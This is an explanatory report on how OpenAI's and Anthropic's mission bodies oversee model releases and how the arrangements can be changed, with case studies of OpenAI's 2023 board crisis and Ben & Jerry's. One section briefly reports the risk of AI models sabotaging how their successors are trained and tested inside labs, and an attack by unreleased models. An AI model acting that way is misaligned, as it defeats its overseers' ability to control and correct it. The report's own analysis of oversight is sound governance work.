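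In principle, a veto also makes it clearer who is responsible for a release. If OpenAI releases a model that causes a disaster, people can ask the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) why it did not stop it. At Anthropic, the trustees could blame the directors, and the directors could blame the chief executive. But this clarity does little good while the SSC's decisions are secret. Anthropic's public reports leave out important evidence, but they let outsiders criticize the company's reasoning before anything has gone wrong.

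The veto can also weaken review inside the company, because an executive who knows that a committee will review every model may approve a doubtful one and leave the committee to object. The committee then takes the blame for the delay, since everyone can see what the company loses from it but not the accident it may have prevented. This could explain why the SSC has mostly intervened by asking questions. Trustees who choose directors avoid that pressure, and they can respond to a gradual decline in standards that no single release would reveal.

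The SSC's power is clearly better than the Trust's for stopping a dangerous model that is about to go on sale. Anthropic could get much of the benefit by letting its trustees delay any release for two weeks while the board considered it. The marginal-risk rule shows that the company is willing to give the trustees a direct say. A short hold would be much less disruptive than a full veto, and it would give the Trust time to use its existing power over directors.

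### Models that stay inside the company

The power to halt a release does little against the risks of a model that the company never releases. Anthropic recognizes in its policy that, in the near term, the danger of AI sabotage is greatest inside the major AI companies, where models may be able to influence how their successors are trained and tested. Internal tools may also have fewer restrictions than the products customers use. The Hugging Face attack came from models under development, before any release decision.

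The SSC's authority probably extends to such models. Paragraph 9 of the California Attorney General's memorandum covers safety practices in "model development and deployment", and the mission-only clause is not limited to releases. Paragraph 11 is less helpful because the strongest measure it names is halting a release, and OpenAI could argue that stopping a training run or taking a model away from its own researchers goes further. The better reading is that "mitigation measures" include both, since the committee could hardly oversee development without them. But all the interventions Kolter described concerned delays before release, so there is no public sign that the SSC has used its authority in this way.

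OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to models that the company uses internally. In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework and notes that it largely covers models available outside the company. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the newer policy, but the stricter promises about internal use are in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI adopted voluntarily.

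Anthropic's policy covers internal models more explicitly. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on development as well as release. Risk Reports must cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, including any that carry out large-scale research without human help. But Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses such risks, and it can use the model in the meantime. The trustees may learn of the risks sooner through Anthropic's briefings, but they have no general right to approve the model's first use.

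If a mission body blocks the sale of a powerful model but lets the company keep using it, the model can still help build a more dangerous successor. The company loses revenue, but the risk that worried the mission body may keep growing. This gap matters more as AI does more of the research. Zinner quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the company "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up its work.

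Releases are easier to oversee than internal use because they have a date, a published safety assessment and a public waiting for them. Internal use can begin with a few researchers and spread until most of the company depends on the model. OpenAI and Anthropic could create a similar checkpoint by treating the first broad internal use of a new frontier model as a release. OpenAI would need approval from its Safety and Security Committee at that point, and Anthropic would have to send its trustees the risk analysis before its researchers started work with the model.

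## How the arrangement can be changed or ended

A mission body's powers depend on rules that can be changed, most of which are in the company's charter. In Delaware, the board normally proposes a charter amendment, and the holders of a majority of the voting stock then approve it. A class of shares also gets its own vote on an amendment that would harm its special rights. OpenAI and Anthropic have each added conditions to this default.

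| Change | Who must agree at OpenAI Group | Who must agree at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Stated mission | Board, stockholders and the Foundation, after notice to California | Board and stockholders |
| Mission body's right to elect directors | Board, stockholders and the Foundation, after notice to California; or the Foundation alone, by giving up its Class N stock | Normally the Trust, with the board or the other stockholders; the override is an exception |
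| Merger or sale | Board, stockholders and the Foundation, after notice to California if control changes | Board and stockholders |
| New voting shares | Board and the Foundation, with an exception for some Class B stock | Board, plus stockholders if the charter does not already authorize the shares |
| PBC status | As for the mission | As for the mission |

At Anthropic, the founders in practice control the stockholder vote as long as most of them agree. The Trust's directors can protect the mission by refusing to propose an amendment. Some changes may also need the employees' support, since their Class E stock gives them a vote on what Popular AI calls "specified protections".

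### Six matters that need the Foundation's approval

Paragraph 7 of the California Attorney General's memorandum lists six things OpenAI Group cannot do without the Foundation's written approval:

1. Amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines.
2. Amend Article III of its charter, which states the mission.
3. Sell its material assets or agree to a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that usually covers mergers and sales that give control to new owners.
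4. Issue more Class N stock.
5. Issue or create other shares that vote on directors, apart from the exception for Class B stock.
6. Amend the charter or bylaws in a way that harms the Class N holder in particular.

The sixth item applies to changes made "by way of merger or otherwise". Delaware courts treat a merger as a different act from a charter amendment, so without those words the Group might avoid the approval requirement by merging into a shell company whose charter gave the Foundation fewer rights.

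The list does not mention PBC status, but a PBC has to name its public benefit in its charter, so dropping the status would almost certainly require amending Article III, which needs approval. The clause that makes directors consider only the mission on safety issues is less secure. The list protects it if it is part of Article III, or if removing it would hurt the Class N holder more than other stockholders. Otherwise, the Foundation would have to rely on its appointees to the Group's board not to propose the change.

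Under paragraph 19, the Foundation must also give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the Group, a change to the Group's mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. A move could affect the attorney general's authority over the Foundation, which depends on the Foundation doing business or holding assets in the state.

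A notice that omits any material fact does not count as filed, so the 21 days do not begin. The attorney general can hire experts to review the transaction and charge the reasonable cost to the Foundation. Even so, 21 days is very little time to assess a merger of this size. The memorandum gives the attorney general no express veto, so any power to stop the transaction would have to come from charity law.

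### Giving up the Class N stock

The Foundation's right to appoint directors and its six approval rights last only while it holds Class N stock. Under paragraph 2, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up the stock. Nine of the board's 11 members also sit on the Group's board, so they could approve giving it up even if both safety specialists, Kolter and Christiano, voted against it.

To give up control, the Foundation's directors would need a reason that served the mission, because the memorandum confirms that they owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public. If investors offered the Foundation another $50 billion of ordinary shares in exchange for its Class N stock, for example, the directors could argue that using the money for grants to cure diseases would do more good than keeping control to prevent accidents. This would be hard to disprove, because the grants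 would have visible results and the accidents might never happen.

It is not entirely clear whether the Foundation would have to warn California first. Paragraph 19 does not list giving up the stock among its four changes, and the Foundation might not need a charter amendment to do it. But losing the power to appoint every director is a change of control in any ordinary sense, so the better reading is that the 21-day notice requirement applies. The Foundation cannot avoid this duty by withdrawing from the memorandum, which ends only if both sides consent in writing.

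Some protections do not expressly depend on the Class N stock. The Safety and Security Committee's approval right comes from a contract between the Foundation and the Group, and the Group needs the Foundation's consent to end its agreement to supply staff and services. The mission-only clause would also stay in the charter. But all of these would then depend on a board elected by other stockholders, which could contest the committee's decisions or propose removing the clause.

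The Foundation would still have its ordinary shares, about 26% of the company at the restructuring. If it voted them all against an amendment that needed a simple majority, just over two-thirds of the other shares would have to vote in favor. That would be difficult, but a popular management could achieve it. It would be safer if the Foundation could give up the stock only with the approval of the directors who serve only the Foundation.

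### What a share offering would change at OpenAI

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus but said an offering "may be a while", according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a guide for investors. An offering would not in itself end the Foundation's control, because issuing more shares does not reduce the Class N rights.

The Foundation would have to approve the public offering if the new shares carried a vote on directors. The Class B exception covers acquisitions and the authorization of additional Class B shares, but not their sale to the public. A special voting share for Sam Altman, like the one Anthropic's founders received, would also need approval if it carried a vote on directors. The Foundation therefore has its strongest bargaining position before the offering, when it could, for example, ask for a tighter rule on giving up its Class N stock.

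Dilution would weaken the Foundation slightly. At present, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to vote to remove a Group director against the Foundation's wishes. If new shares made up a tenth of the company, the Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 23.4%, and holders of about 87% of the other shares could remove a director.

A listing would have a larger effect on incentives. Once the shares traded, the directors would see every day what investors thought of a delayed model, and an activist fund could estimate what the Foundation's control was worth and campaign for its sale. But outsiders would learn more. Anthropic's prospectus came with 33 exhibits, including its charter documents and main financing contracts. A similar filing by OpenAI could include the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right. Publishing that contract would settle whether a model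 must wait until the committee finishes its review.

OpenAI might also qualify for the "controlled company" exemption that Anthropic has used, but the memorandum would still require its nominating committee to be independent.

### The override of Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic planned for the possibility that the Trust would be a mistake. In 2023, it expected most changes to come by agreement, either between the trustees and the board or between the trustees and the other stockholders. But it also created "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who worked on the design, described this as protection for stockholders. The required supermajority was to rise as the Trust gained board seats, because the company would have more experience of the arrangement and its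 technology would be more powerful.

Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses an AI model to check its entries, lists the threshold under an earlier charter as 75% of the voting power until November 2025 and 85% afterward. According to the site's check of the 75% figure, the count excluded the Trust's own stock and non-voting preferred shares, and majorities of the founders' and preferred stock provided an alternative route. These figures are less reliable than a lawyer's reading of the charter would be. If they are right, the rise to 85% may have protected the Trust less than it appeared to, because founders and venture investors who agreed could use the alternative route.

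The charter had changed by September 2026, and loops found nothing in the new version that let other stockholders overrule the Trust. Converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes. loops concluded that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had kept private since 2023. On 22 October, Bilanz still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed.

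Four days later, Anthropic published the trust agreement as exhibit 99.1 to its prospectus and the founders' agreement as exhibit 99.2, as Rijo reported. This was an important improvement, because anyone assessing the Trust had previously had to guess under what conditions it could lose its powers.

According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders can now overrule the Trust if the employees join them. For example, if the nominating committee rejects the Trust's choice for its fourth board seat and the employees side with the committee, the Trust cannot fill the seat that would give it a majority. The founders and employees could therefore hold the Trust to three of six directors without amending the trust agreement.

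The people most able to overrule the Trust have changed. Under the earlier rules, investors had a large part in any override, but they now cannot win a general stockholder vote against united founders. This protects the trustees from a campaign by investors, but much less from the company's own leaders, whose conduct the Trust is supposed to check.

The employees' role makes an override harder than if the founders could act alone, because staff who believed management had abandoned the mission could refuse to help. Rijo notes that employees lose their Class E stock if they join a rival, which prevents a competitor from gaining votes by hiring them. But many employees also own ordinary shares, and an override vote is most likely in a dispute over something like a safety delay that lowers the share price. If the price fell by a fifth, someone with $3 million of stock would lose $600,000 on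 paper, and the founders would be telling that person that the trustees were to blame.

Anthropic's creation of the founders' share is the best example so far of how the arrangement can change. The Information reported that the company asked stockholders to approve it. The board also had to propose the charter amendment. At the time, the Trust had elected three of the six directors. Two of the other directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, stood to gain voting power. If they abstained for that reason, the Trust's appointees were three of the four directors left to decide, and they must have accepted the plan or failed to stop it.

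The largest change to Anthropic's governance since 2023 went through the ordinary procedure and required no override. At least some of the directors the Trust had chosen presumably supported it, and they may have had good reasons.

### When the founders leave

The founders can reduce their financial stake without losing control. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, and Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% and keep their say over the special share. Giving away equity weakens their personal reason to favor profit, but it also could let seven people control most stockholder votes while bearing very little of the financial loss from a mistake.

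Once fewer than three founders remain and their share lapses, holders of Class A stock will decide stockholder votes on mergers, the mission and PBC status. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the Trust will continue to elect most of the board. A major change would need support from both the directors elected by the Trust, who control what the board proposes, and the Class A holders, who decide whether it passes.

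Suppose that in 2040 only two founders remain, and a larger technology company offers to buy Anthropic at twice its market price. Most Class A holders want to accept, but the Trust's four directors could refuse to put the merger to a vote, and the stockholders could not replace them. Today, most of the founders would also have to favor the sale. After the founders have gone, the Trust's directors would be the mission's only protection against a buyer.

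The founders' departure could also make the Trust more secure, because the people best placed to lead an override would have left. But the trustees of 2040 will probably have no personal connection to those the founders helped select in 2023, and nobody can predict how they will interpret the mission.

Anthropic has also provided for the end of the Trust's share. KSL quotes the company as saying that such provisions aim to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit terms, but this would offer little protection, because the new holder could choose four directors and PBC law lets directors give the public benefit as little weight as they honestly think right.

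### Leaving PBC status

A Delaware company can stop being a PBC if its board proposes the change and a simple majority of the voting stock approves it, unless its charter sets a higher threshold. When Delaware introduced the form in 2013, it required the approval of two-thirds of every class of stock, including non-voting classes. In 2015 it reduced this to two-thirds of the stock entitled to vote. Amendments that took effect in July 2020 removed the special requirement and left the ordinary majority rule in place.

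The same amendments made it easier for ordinary companies to become PBCs, which had originally required approval from 90% of every class of stock. Delaware wanted more companies to adopt the form, and investors are more willing to back a PBC if it can become an ordinary company again. But the amendments also made PBC status much less of a commitment.

The change would affect the two AI companies considerably if they had no protections of their own. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% is just enough for a simple majority, but under the two-thirds rule they would also have needed about a third of the Class A votes. At OpenAI, if the Foundation had given up its Class N stock but kept a 26% stake, leaving would have required the votes of about 90% of the other shares under the old rule, compared with about 68% under the current one.

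In practice, the mission body is the main obstacle to dropping PBC status at both companies. The Foundation can withhold its approval, and the Trust's directors can decline to propose the change. PBC status itself does little to protect the mission body's powers.

xAI shows how easily a company without such a body can leave. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, where Delaware's voting rules did not apply, and it gave up the status in May 2024. It does not appear to have announced the change or explained it. Musk had sued OpenAI a few months earlier for abandoning its own founding mission. Since he controlled xAI, a stricter vote would probably have made little difference.

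According to Transform Finance's *Governance is a Design Problem* (2026), the shoe company Allbirds went public in 2021 as a PBC with environmental conservation in its charter, and its co-founders held shares with ten times the normal voting power. Sales then fell for years, Nasdaq threatened to delist the company, and the co-founder who was chief executive left. Allbirds sold its shoe business for $39 million, renamed itself NewBird AI and planned to supply computing power for AI, which uses a lot of energy. It asked its stockholders to remove the environmental commitments from the charter, and the proposal was still pending in July 2026.

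A company can remove those commitments and remain a PBC by naming a different public benefit. But that would hardly matter to someone who had bought Allbirds shares because of its environmental purpose.

Transform Finance argues that the extra votes held by Allbirds' founders protected the company's mission only while the founders stayed, and that an independent trustee who could block charter amendments could have lasted longer. Anthropic has both kinds of protection. Its founders' share will lapse, as Allbirds' protection did, but its Trust will remain.

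It is less clear that a trustee should have blocked the Allbirds amendment. By then, the company had sold the business to which its environmental purpose applied. A trustee could have stopped it from entering an energy-intensive industry, but perhaps only by forcing it to close and return its remaining money. That might have been the right result for the environment, although it would have hurt stockholders and any remaining employees.

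### How hard change should be

In 2023, Anthropic recognized that the Trust had to withstand attempts to get around it when the stakes were high, but also thought it unlikely that anyone would get such an experiment right the first time. An arrangement that is easy to change will tend to fail when it matters most, because people have the strongest reason to change it when the mission becomes expensive. But making change almost impossible keeps bad trustees and outdated purposes in place. Fortune reports that law professor Jesse Fried also thinks guardians whom nobody can overrule may end up defeating their own mission.

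Higher voting thresholds only partly solve the problem. Anthropic's idea of raising them over time was sensible, because a young institution has more errors to correct. But a threshold doesn't account for why stockholders want a change. If a delayed model would earn $100 billion, 85% of them may vote to overrule the trustees just for the money. Far fewer may bother to vote against corrupt trustees while the share price is rising.

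How hard each arrangement is to change depends on who wants to change it. OpenAI's is hard for investors to undo but fairly easy for the Foundation's own directors, most of whom also run the company. Anthropic's is hard for outside investors to change and easier for founders and employees acting together. Both companies have guarded most carefully against changes by outsiders, although pressure to relax a safety rule may well come from inside.

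Another approach uses assets instead of votes. Suz Mac Cormac, a corporate lawyer interviewed by Transform Finance, suggests that a mission body could own the key technology and license it to the company, which would lose the license if it broke the conditions. In another version, a charity would automatically receive a license to the technology if the company abandoned its purpose. Either arrangement would be difficult to undo by amending a charter.

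These ideas suit a seed company or a climate business better than a frontier AI developer. Withdrawing a license from a company with millions of customers would be so disruptive that a mission body would hesitate to do it. Giving a second organization access to a dangerous model could increase the risk the mission body wanted to reduce, and few charities could afford the computing power to run it.

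Delay would probably work better. Anthropic could require two votes, a year apart, to overrule the Trust, and publish the trustees' objections before each. OpenAI's Foundation could accept the same rule for giving up its Class N stock. If the trustees really were incompetent, they would probably still look incompetent a year later. But managers who wanted to release a profitable model over the trustees' objections would gain little, because the model would be out of date by the second vote. A company with harmful trustees would have to put up with them for another year, though a court could deal with the worst cases sooner if someone had the right to bring them.

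## The November 2023 dismissal at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later, it agreed to reinstate him under pressure from employees, investors and business partners, who had no vote in the decision. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

### The capped-profit structure

From 2019 until the 2025 restructuring, investors in OpenAI invested in a for-profit company that the original nonprofit controlled. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company because any returns above each investor's cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later rounds.

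TIME explained in 2024 that investors did not elect the nonprofit's directors and that the directors had no duty to increase profits. According to Not For Private Gain, the nonprofit had full management control of the for-profit, which was contractually required to put the mission first. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission could cost them some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold such stakes, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

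The cap on returns still left investors with a large financial stake in OpenAI. Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that Microsoft had a target return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, or about seven times the amount invested. The target was to grow by 20% a year from 2025. Under the 2023 terms, the nonprofit would collect the surplus only after OpenAI had paid out $275 billion, of which the nonprofit's share was about 2%. Unless OpenAI became extremely profitable, its investors therefore had much the same interest in its growth as investors in an ordinary company.

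### From dismissal to return

The nonprofit's board had eight members in 2019 and six by November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The others were Adam D'Angelo, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). Replacing him became feasible only after several directors had left in quick succession. Sutskever's support gave the three outside directors four of the six votes.

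At the outsiders' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it to them as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

The board announced its decision on a Friday. OpenAI (2023) said the board dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chair and expected him to keep his job, but he left with Altman.

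By Saturday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to employ people leaving OpenAI. That weekend, OpenAI's board discussed merging with Anthropic and making Dario Amodei chief executive, as Field and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the merger, and the talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. OpenAI had already warned in 2019 that it might merge with an organization that shared its values, even if investors received nothing.

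Within two days of the dismissal, the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. On Monday, employees told the directors that they might join Altman at Microsoft unless the whole board resigned, and that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, in a letter quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed it, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever signed too, although he was one of the directors. He later testified that he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026).

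Employees also had a financial reason to sign. TIME notes that they held equity in a company worth more than $80 billion. Press reports at the time described a pending deal that would let them sell some of it to investors, and OpenAI's collapse would probably have ended that deal. Many may also have thought the board was wrong.

On 21 November, the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. OpenAI also gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat, which Microsoft later relinquished. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, along with three new directors.

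### Why legal control did not hold

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not make anyone keep working for OpenAI. One researcher who threatens to quit has little influence, but if nearly all the researchers had left, the directors would have controlled a company that could no longer do its work.

Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave believable because it removed most of the personal risk. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. Even a director who cared nothing for profit had a reason to give in, because staff who moved to Microsoft would continue similar research at an ordinary corporation with no nonprofit overseeing it.

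Nobody knows how many employees would have resigned. Signing the letter was easier than resigning, and the employees wrote only that they "may choose to resign". After his return, Altman told them that OpenAI had not lost a single employee. The directors could have waited to see who left, but if they had been wrong to doubt the threat, they might have had no company left to oversee.

Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to its technology. During the crisis, Nadella said publicly that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". He testified that he had been reassuring customers that the technology would survive. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who has four children with Musk, called the remark "terrifying" because it suggested complete control, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026).

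The board weakened its position by explaining so little. Altman testified that the directors would not tell him why they thought he had not been candid (Lopatto and Field, 2026). Nadella couldn't get a clear answer either. Without examples, employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors most had probably never met.

Murati could have helped the board, since most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from her. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she testified that Altman was "creating chaos" and was sometimes deceptive, but that she had wanted him to remain and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Toner complained that Murati would not tell her staff about her part in the decision and was waiting to see which way the wind blew, and that "she didn't realize that she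 was the wind" (Big Technology, *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*). The board had promised a "seamless transition" with Murati as interim chief, but she wanted Altman back.

### What is documented and what is disputed

Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of the settlement, hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. Its lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of their findings but not the report itself. The lawyers found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry, and without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond.

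The testimony supports these criticisms of the process. Toner confirmed that neither Altman nor Brockman had been able to give his side. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He also admitted relying on secondhand information. His memo included an allegation from Murati about a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. He had not checked it with the colleague involved, and he testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

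Whether Altman deceived the board is still disputed. Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Altman denied trying to deceive them and said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings". The trial concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose, so the jury did not have to decide who was right about the dismissal.

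The directors' complaint that they were poorly informed has better support. Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. Zilis, then a board member, testified that the entire board had "voiced extreme concern" about not being told beforehand. Zilis's closeness to Musk is a reason for caution, but Toner's account agrees with hers.

Safety's role in the dismissal is harder to determine. WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. In court, however, McCauley linked the board's doubts about its oversight to her expectation that the stakes for AI safety would rise. The two accounts are compatible, because the directors were probably not trying to stop a particular model, but they could not oversee safety if they did not believe the chief executive.

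Sutskever's deposition also supports the employees' most damaging claim. They had written that the board told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever confirmed that Toner had said something to that effect. She had a point legally, because the nonprofit existed to benefit humanity and not to preserve a business, but saying this to executives whose support the board needed was disastrous. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think the company was in them.

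Microsoft's role in choosing the new board is partly documented. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Nadella acknowledged he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two. He described this as making suggestions and denied demanding Altman's return. Taylor testified that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one. Musk's lawyers argued that a for-profit corporation had in effect chosen the nonprofit's directors. Microsoft had no legal right to reject anyone, but the board was trying to keep its staff from moving to Microsoft and could hardly ignore the company's objections.

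### Competing lessons

One interpretation is that a mission board cannot withstand financial pressure. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, described the crisis to California's attorney general as a fight between the nonprofit and the for-profit, which the for-profit won despite the law and OpenAI's own rules. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* attributes this weakness to AI start-ups' unusually heavy dependence on scarce talent and large technology companies, which means that safeguards aimed at traditional stockholders do not cover other influential parties with a financial interest. Toner and McCauley later concluded that self-regulation would be unenforceable under the pressure of "immense profit incentives", and called on governments to act.

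Another view is that this board used its power badly. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, said that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. If so, the directors erred in how they carried out the dismissal. They could have interviewed the people named in Sutskever's memo, confirmed Murati's support and prepared a public explanation with examples. Each step would have made Altman more likely to hear of the plan and organize against it, as Sutskever feared. But secrecy only delayed that resistance until after the announcement, when the board could not counter it.

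Another interpretation is that the structure worked until the directors gave way. It allowed them to dismiss a successful chief executive without asking investors, and they themselves decided to reverse course. McDonnell and Rozenshtein see both the promise and the limits of nonprofit control in the episode. Aprill and Chan Loui observed that the old structure's protection of charitable purposes would depend on how the directors carried out their duties. This is legally accurate, but the dismissal lasted only four days and did little for OpenAI's mission.

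The board's mistakes best explain why it lost so quickly, but even a careful dismissal would have been dangerous because the board depended on the staff and Microsoft. The crisis does not show whether a board with published evidence and a willing successor would have held out, because this board had neither.

### What the later arrangements address

| Weakness in 2023 | OpenAI since | Anthropic |
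|---|---|---|
| Management told the board too little | The chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sees the Group board's papers | Trustees receive briefings and Risk Reports |
| The board went straight to dismissal | The SSC can delay a single model | The Trust can refuse to approve some Risk Reports |
| Staff could leave together | No known change | Employees have a limited vote but can still leave |
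| A partner could hire them | No known change | Several partners could hire them |
| No successor was ready | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |

The SSC's power to delay a model is probably OpenAI's most useful improvement. The old board could have ordered a delay too, but a committee that regularly reviews models can do so without starting a fight over who runs the company. Employees are much less likely to threaten to resign over a two-week delay than over the loss of their chief executive.

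OpenAI has done less about the pressures that defeated the board. Since 2025, returns have had no cap, so employees who own shares have more to lose if a dispute damages the company. WIRED reports that Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion in May 2026. Another open conflict is less likely, mainly because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

Anthropic's investors and clients asked that weekend in 2023 whether the same thing could happen there. Brian Israel, then its general counsel, told them it could not. According to TIME, one of his reasons was that even directors whom the Trust elects owe duties to stockholders, so they probably could not do anything as drastic. This limit was reassuring for investors, but it also meant that the Trust offered less protection in an emergency.

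If the Trust's directors voted to dismiss Dario Amodei, he would be in a stronger position than Altman was. Altman had no equity in OpenAI at the time, whereas Amodei shares control of the founders' votes. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all have the computing power to take in employees who left with him.

Anthropic's employees now have a formal vote in disputes over one Trust director. OpenAI's staff had no such vote in 2023, and their power came entirely from their ability to leave. A formal vote lets employees object without threatening the company's survival, but Anthropic's would not cover the dismissal of a chief executive. In that case, its employees would have to rely on their ability to leave, as OpenAI's staff did.

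Neither the Foundation nor the Trust can remove that power, but both can prepare for it. They could privately agree on a willing successor, record serious concerns as they arise, and decide in advance how much of the evidence to publish. They could do all of this without changing a charter or asking investors for permission.

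## The case against independent mission guardians

Most critics of mission bodies expect them to give in to investors, as OpenAI's board did in 2023. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that such bodies can also do too much. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream company known for its progressive politics. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed that an independent board would remain responsible for its social mission. Unilever and the board kept their disagreements private for about 20 years, then fought in public and in court.

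### What each side controlled

Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's for $43.60 a share in a deal worth $326 million, according to Just Food. The merger agreement, an exhibit to the *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022), divided authority by subject.

| Subject | Who had authority | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Social mission | Independent board | The "historical" mission, which could evolve consistently with its past |
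| Brand integrity | Independent board | Could block the chief executive on new products, product standards, marketing and trademark licensing |
| Finance and operations | Unilever | Also covered everything not given to the board |
| Chief executive | Unilever | Had to consult one or two directors first |
| Annual business plan | Unilever | Had the last word, subject to the board's mission and brand powers |

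Unilever chose one of the 11 directors, and the chief executive held another seat. The other nine picked their own successors, and Unilever could remove them only at their colleagues' request. But they had no control over staff, who reported to the chief executive.

The agreement gave the board "primary responsibility" for the mission and the brand, and gave Unilever "primary responsibility for the financial and operational aspects". It did not specify who would decide when a matter involved both. One clause helped the board by forbidding Unilever to stop the company from meeting its obligations under the arrangement. But the board's veto covered only "any action by the CEO", with no mention of Unilever's own actions.

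At first, both sides compromised. According to the board, its objections in 2008 persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. Closing a factory is an operational matter, so Unilever could have insisted on deciding alone.

### Sales in the occupied territories

Avi Zinger had sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream under license in Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories since the late 1980s. In July 2020 Ben & Jerry's board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told management to plan to end sales in Israeli settlements. Zinger kept selling there, apparently because Israeli law forbids companies from refusing sales based on location.

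In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that selling in the territories was inconsistent with its values and that it would let Zinger's license expire at the end of 2022. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, added that the ice cream would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC News that this was not its position.

The board based its decision on its responsibility for the mission and the brand. Unilever claimed the right to make its own arrangements with Zinger. The text supported both positions, because a license is both a use of the trademark and a source of revenue.

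Fried and Reiter think the Ben & Jerry's board went beyond the company's historical mission, which they describe as sustainability, philanthropy, support for nonprofits and opposition to certain ingredients. They add that the company's articles call the mission "nonpartisan". But the merger agreement calls its list of priorities only "illustrative", and the articles also include eliminating injustices in international communities. Still, Ben & Jerry's had sold ice cream in Israel for more than 30 years, so ending sales was hard to present as part of its historical mission. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the decision fit the mission, and the agreement did not name anyone to decide.

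At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of the company's stock. Fried and Reiter also point to a fall of almost $10 billion in Unilever's market value and the later departure of its chief executive. The board's decision probably explains only part of either. Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and press reports cited in the paper link the falling share price to commodity costs and the departure to trouble over a bid for a GSK business.

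In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The Ben & Jerry's board voted 5–2 to sue Unilever, with Unilever's two appointees opposed (Fortune, 2022). The board argued that Unilever had given away part of a brand the directors were supposed to protect. Unilever replied that it had been entitled to make the deal. This time Unilever itself had acted, and the clause on the board's veto did not mention actions by the owner.

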